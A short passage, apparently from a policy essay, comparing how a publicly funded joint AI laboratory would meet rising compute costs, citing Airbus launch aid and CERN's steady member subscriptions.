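Companies can meet rising costs from sales or by raising more capital when a model does well. A joint project could also sell access to its models, but it would be competing with developers that already have the customers. Its advantage is that public funding can carry a project through a bad period, as launch aid did for Airbus in the mid-1970s. If private investment in AI fell sharply, a joint laboratory with secure funding might catch up while its competitors were cutting back. Without such a fall, its members would have to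 roughly double their contributions each year for as long as the leading developers kept increasing their spending at that rate. CERN's members, by contrast, pay a fairly steady subscription, which suits accelerators that run for decades.
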